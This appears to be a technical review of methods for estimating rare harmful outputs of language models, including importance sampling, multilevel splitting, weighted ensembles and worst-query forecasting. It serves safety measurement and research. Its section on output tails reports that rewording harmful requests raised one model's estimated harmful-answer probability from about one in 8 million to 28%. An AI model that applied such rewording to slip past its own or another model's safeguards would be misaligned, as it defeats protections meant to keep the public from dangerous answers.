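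Standard checks would not reveal the problem. If all 100,000 sampled outputs have the same reward, all the weights are equal and the estimated variance is zero. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove more generally that the estimated variance is an unreliable test, because it will probably fall below any chosen tolerance by a sample size that doesn't depend on the estimation problem. They suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total instead, but they also give a counterexample in which one of N equally likely outputs receives half of the target's probability. The largest share is misleadingly small until the sample includes that output.

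If a behavior is absent from 100,000 independent samples of the base model, its probability under that model is below about 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. Tilting multiplies the behavior's odds by at most $e^{\beta R}$, where R is the width of the reward range, so its probability after tilting stays below 1% if βR is at most 5.8. At β = 20, this means R can be at most 0.29. For a wider range, these samples alone don't guarantee that the probability stays below 1%.

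### Rare inputs and a fixed output

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a random input leads a model to output a particular next token. The model always output its most likely token, so all the randomness came from the input.

The experiments used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight artificial input distributions, such as random English words or pieces of Python code. Running each model on $2^{32}$ inputs (about 4.3 billion) gave the true probabilities. For each model and distribution, the experiments used 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was allowed only $2^{16}$ (65,536) model calls.

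Two methods use importance sampling with proposals that favor inputs on which the target token scores highly. Wu and Hilton note that such a proposal maximizes the average score minus a KL penalty, so it is itself a tilted distribution. Two other methods extrapolate from the model's internal activations and don't need to find an input that triggers the token. One of them splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns 65,536 activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it assumes the parts are independent.

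Importance sampling and extrapolation both beat direct sampling, and importance sampling generally did best. Wu and Hilton were still interested in extrapolation because importance sampling is at least as hard as searching for a bad input, and fails if that search fails.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tried a third approach in the same setting, adaptive multilevel splitting, which divides a rare event into a series of less rare steps. At each step, the method discards activations that score below a threshold, copies the rest, and moves the copies at random before raising the threshold. If a tenth of the activations pass each of six thresholds, the estimated probability is $0.1^6$, or one in a million.

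The best method depended on how Parulekar and Liu scored errors. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the recombination method could do best because it tends to overestimate. The scoring rule also matters because importance sampling over inputs often returned exactly zero, which incurs an infinite penalty under the original rule. Wu and Hilton had avoided this by adjusting the estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have.

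These tests have unusually good reference values, but they are far from predicting what a chatbot will do. The models are tiny, the inputs are mostly nonsense, and the event is a single token. Splitting also relies on a fitted approximation to the distribution of activations, so any errors in that approximation affect its estimates.

### The output tail of a single query

Randomness in a chatbot's answers also affects how many requests it ever answers harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled five safety-trained models 10,000 times on each of 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests when sampled 10,000 times. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

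To measure these probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues used a less safe version of each model as the proposal. They sampled answers from it, had another model judge which were harmful, and weighted each harmful answer by its density ratio. They chose the proposal's settings using a tenth of the requests. The estimates generally agreed with direct sampling, with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. In smaller tests on sycophancy and hallucination, the method helped most when the behavior was rarest.

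The estimates also showed that the tail is sensitive to wording. Another language model rewrote each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. In one case, the estimated probability that Llama 3.1 8B would answer harmfully was about one in 8 million for the original wording and 28% for the worst rewrite. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such differences, but direct sampling confirmed the pattern. With 100 answers per request, the model answered harmfully at least once on 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewrites.

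This is good evidence for the method at probabilities down to about one in 10,000. The evidence is weak for much smaller estimates, some as low as $5\times10^{-12}$, because 10,000 direct samples can't verify them and the main comparison left out requests for which direct sampling found nothing.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid a proposal model altogether. Their method generates many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to decide which partial answers deserve more continuations:

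1. Start with N empty answers, each with weight 1/N.
2. Extend every answer by several tokens with the original model.
3. Group partial answers that seem similarly likely to end in the rare event.
4. Copy or drop answers at random so that each group has about the same number, and divide each group's total weight equally among its members.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the answers are complete, then add up the weights of those in which the event occurred.

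Suppose 99 of 100 partial answers look harmless and one looks promising. The method would continue 50 of each kind, with a weight of 0.0198 for each harmless answer and 0.0002 for each promising one. The final estimate is correct on average no matter how the method groups the answers, but poor grouping makes it very noisy.

In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. With 14,336 samples per run, the best version of the weighted ensemble was about 2.2 times as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping the partial answers by toxicity alone was less efficient than direct sampling, and grouping them at random gave an estimate of zero in 91% of runs. Liu and colleagues also tested two methods that use proposals, including the one from Angell and colleagues. The spread of the estimates implies that both methods were less efficient than direct sampling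 on this task, although Angell and colleagues reported gains on theirs.

The ranking of the methods' average estimates is less certain. The reference probability came from about a million direct samples, which contained only about 13 toxic stories, so its standard error is about 28%. The best weighted ensemble was within 4% of this value, and the two proposal methods were within 11% and 35%, but error in the reference could account for much of these differences.

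### Forecasting the worst query

A model that answers millions of queries will meet some that are much riskier than any in a test set. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this risk from a small sample of queries. For each query, they measure the probability p that the model's answer shows an unwanted behavior, and convert it to a score $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, suggests that the share of queries with a score above ψ often follows

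$$\ln \Pr(\text{score}>\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

for large ψ. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. Equivalently, $-\ln p$ for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the highest p is about 0.005% among 100 queries and 0.09% among 1,000, then $-\ln p$ has fallen from 10 to 7. The forecast for 10,000 queries is 4.9, which means p = 0.7%, and for a million queries p = 9%.

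In the main test, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 such requests. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250 on average.

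Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which the researchers could compute without sampling. A real harmful answer can take many forms, and estimating its probability by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests, and their forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5. Estimates like those of Angell and colleagues could reduce the compute such forecasts need. Angell and colleagues successfully predicted the risk of unseen requests from their own estimates, but the test was easy because rewrites of the same request could appear in both halves of the data.

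The forecasts extend at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set and assume that future queries come from the same distribution. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyzes what happens when the test set misses an entire type of risky query. It shows that the method normally tends to overestimate risk, which is safer, but that missing a type can make it underestimate risk. If 0.15% of queries are of that type, a test set of 100 has an 86% chance of containing none, while 2,000 later queries have a 95% chance of containing at least one. In one illustrative example, a model was supposed to keep a password secret. The forecast probability of a leak on the worst prompt was about 35%, but the actual probability was 93%.

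### Outputs that the proposal never produces

The methods answer different questions, so a developer can't simply choose the one with the lowest cost.

| Method | What it estimates | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over inputs | How often random inputs lead to a given token | A known input distribution and a search for triggering inputs | Finds no such input and returns zero |
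| Extrapolation or splitting of activations | The same | Access to activations and assumptions about their distribution | Assumes the wrong tail |
| Less safe proposal model | How often one query leads to a bad answer | 500 to 1,000 answers per query and access to the model's weights | Misses kinds of bad answers that the proposal rarely gives |
| Weighted ensemble | The same | 1,024 to 14,336 answers per run and a useful way to group partial answers | Returns zero or a very noisy estimate |
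| Worst-query forecast | The highest risk among many queries | The probability of the behavior for 100 to 1,000 queries | Misses a rare type of query |

The most serious weakness of a proposal is that it may produce one kind of bad output often and another almost never. Suppose a model has two kinds of failure, each with a probability of one in 100,000. The proposal produces the first kind half the time and the second once in 10 million attempts. With 1,000 samples per run, about 9,999 of every 10,000 runs miss the second kind, so their estimates look precise but are about half the true risk. In the remaining run, a single example has a weight of 100 and pushes the estimate to 10%. The estimates are correct on average, but only over far more runs than a developer would do.

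Optimizing a proposal can make this worse. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the optimization that makes a rare event common can also concentrate the proposal on a few examples that are easy to find.

Angell and colleagues can mix their proposal with the original model at each token, so that it can produce every output the original can. But with equal shares of both models, each token can still become half as likely as under the original model, so a 100-token answer can become up to $2^{100}$ times less likely. Choosing one of the two models at random for the whole answer would limit this factor to 2. Even then, finding a failure that only the original model produces would take about twice as many samples as sampling directly from the original.

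The same gap appears if developers later decide to count more outputs as failures. Liu and colleagues set up each method for highly toxic stories, then reused the samples to estimate the probability of broader classes. The proposal methods were within 8% of the reference value for the original class, but their estimates for the broadest class were about 60% too low. The best weighted ensembles stayed within about 2% because they draw every continuation from the original model.

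### Predictions for a model after reward training

None of these experiments used an estimate of a model's tail to predict the tail after further training on a reward, and then checked the prediction. Schwarzer and Niekum came closest. They fine-tuned models to make failures easier to forecast, which reduced the squared forecasting error by a factor of about 60 on the worst prompts in the password task. But they made each forecast from the fine-tuned model's own scores. Their results are evidence that training can change the shape of the tail, so a forecast made before training may no longer apply afterward.

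In principle, a developer could combine a rare-event estimate with the odds formula to estimate how likely a behavior is after tilting. Besides the base probability, the developer would also need the exponential moment of the reward over the rare outputs, which the same weighted samples can estimate. But a proposal that finds ordinary examples of the behavior may miss the few with the highest rewards, which could dominate that moment. Envelope sampling looks for outputs that optimization could make common, but its purpose is to choose outputs for labeling.

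Sampling from a weaker tilt first would make the prediction much easier. If a behavior with base probability p reaches even odds at some β, its odds at half that β are about $\sqrt p$. For a one-in-a-million behavior, those odds are about one in a thousand, so 10,000 samples from the weaker tilt would contain about ten examples. Reweighting those samples would then give a rough prediction for the full β. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Liu and colleagues describe a related method that samples from several distributions with different degrees of bias and combines the results to estimate probabilities under the original model. Their experiments concern the readability of short stories.

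A developer could try this with an early checkpoint from training, but it would work only to the extent that the checkpoint resembles a model with a weaker tilt. Parameters shared between prompts can make a behavior spread in ways the formula doesn't predict, so the developer would still have to test the final model.

Amplification is easier to measure after training than to predict before it. The developer can compute the probability of any sampled text under both models, which gives its exact density ratio. Samples from the trained model can also be used to estimate how common a behavior was in the base model, through importance sampling. If 5% of the trained model's answers show the behavior, 10,000 answers provide about 500 examples. Weighting each example by its base probability divided by its new probability gives an estimate of the behavior's original rate. This could reveal a rise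 from one in a million without millions of base-model samples. The estimate will be too low, and the apparent amplification too large, if the base model mostly showed the behavior in forms that training has since made rare.
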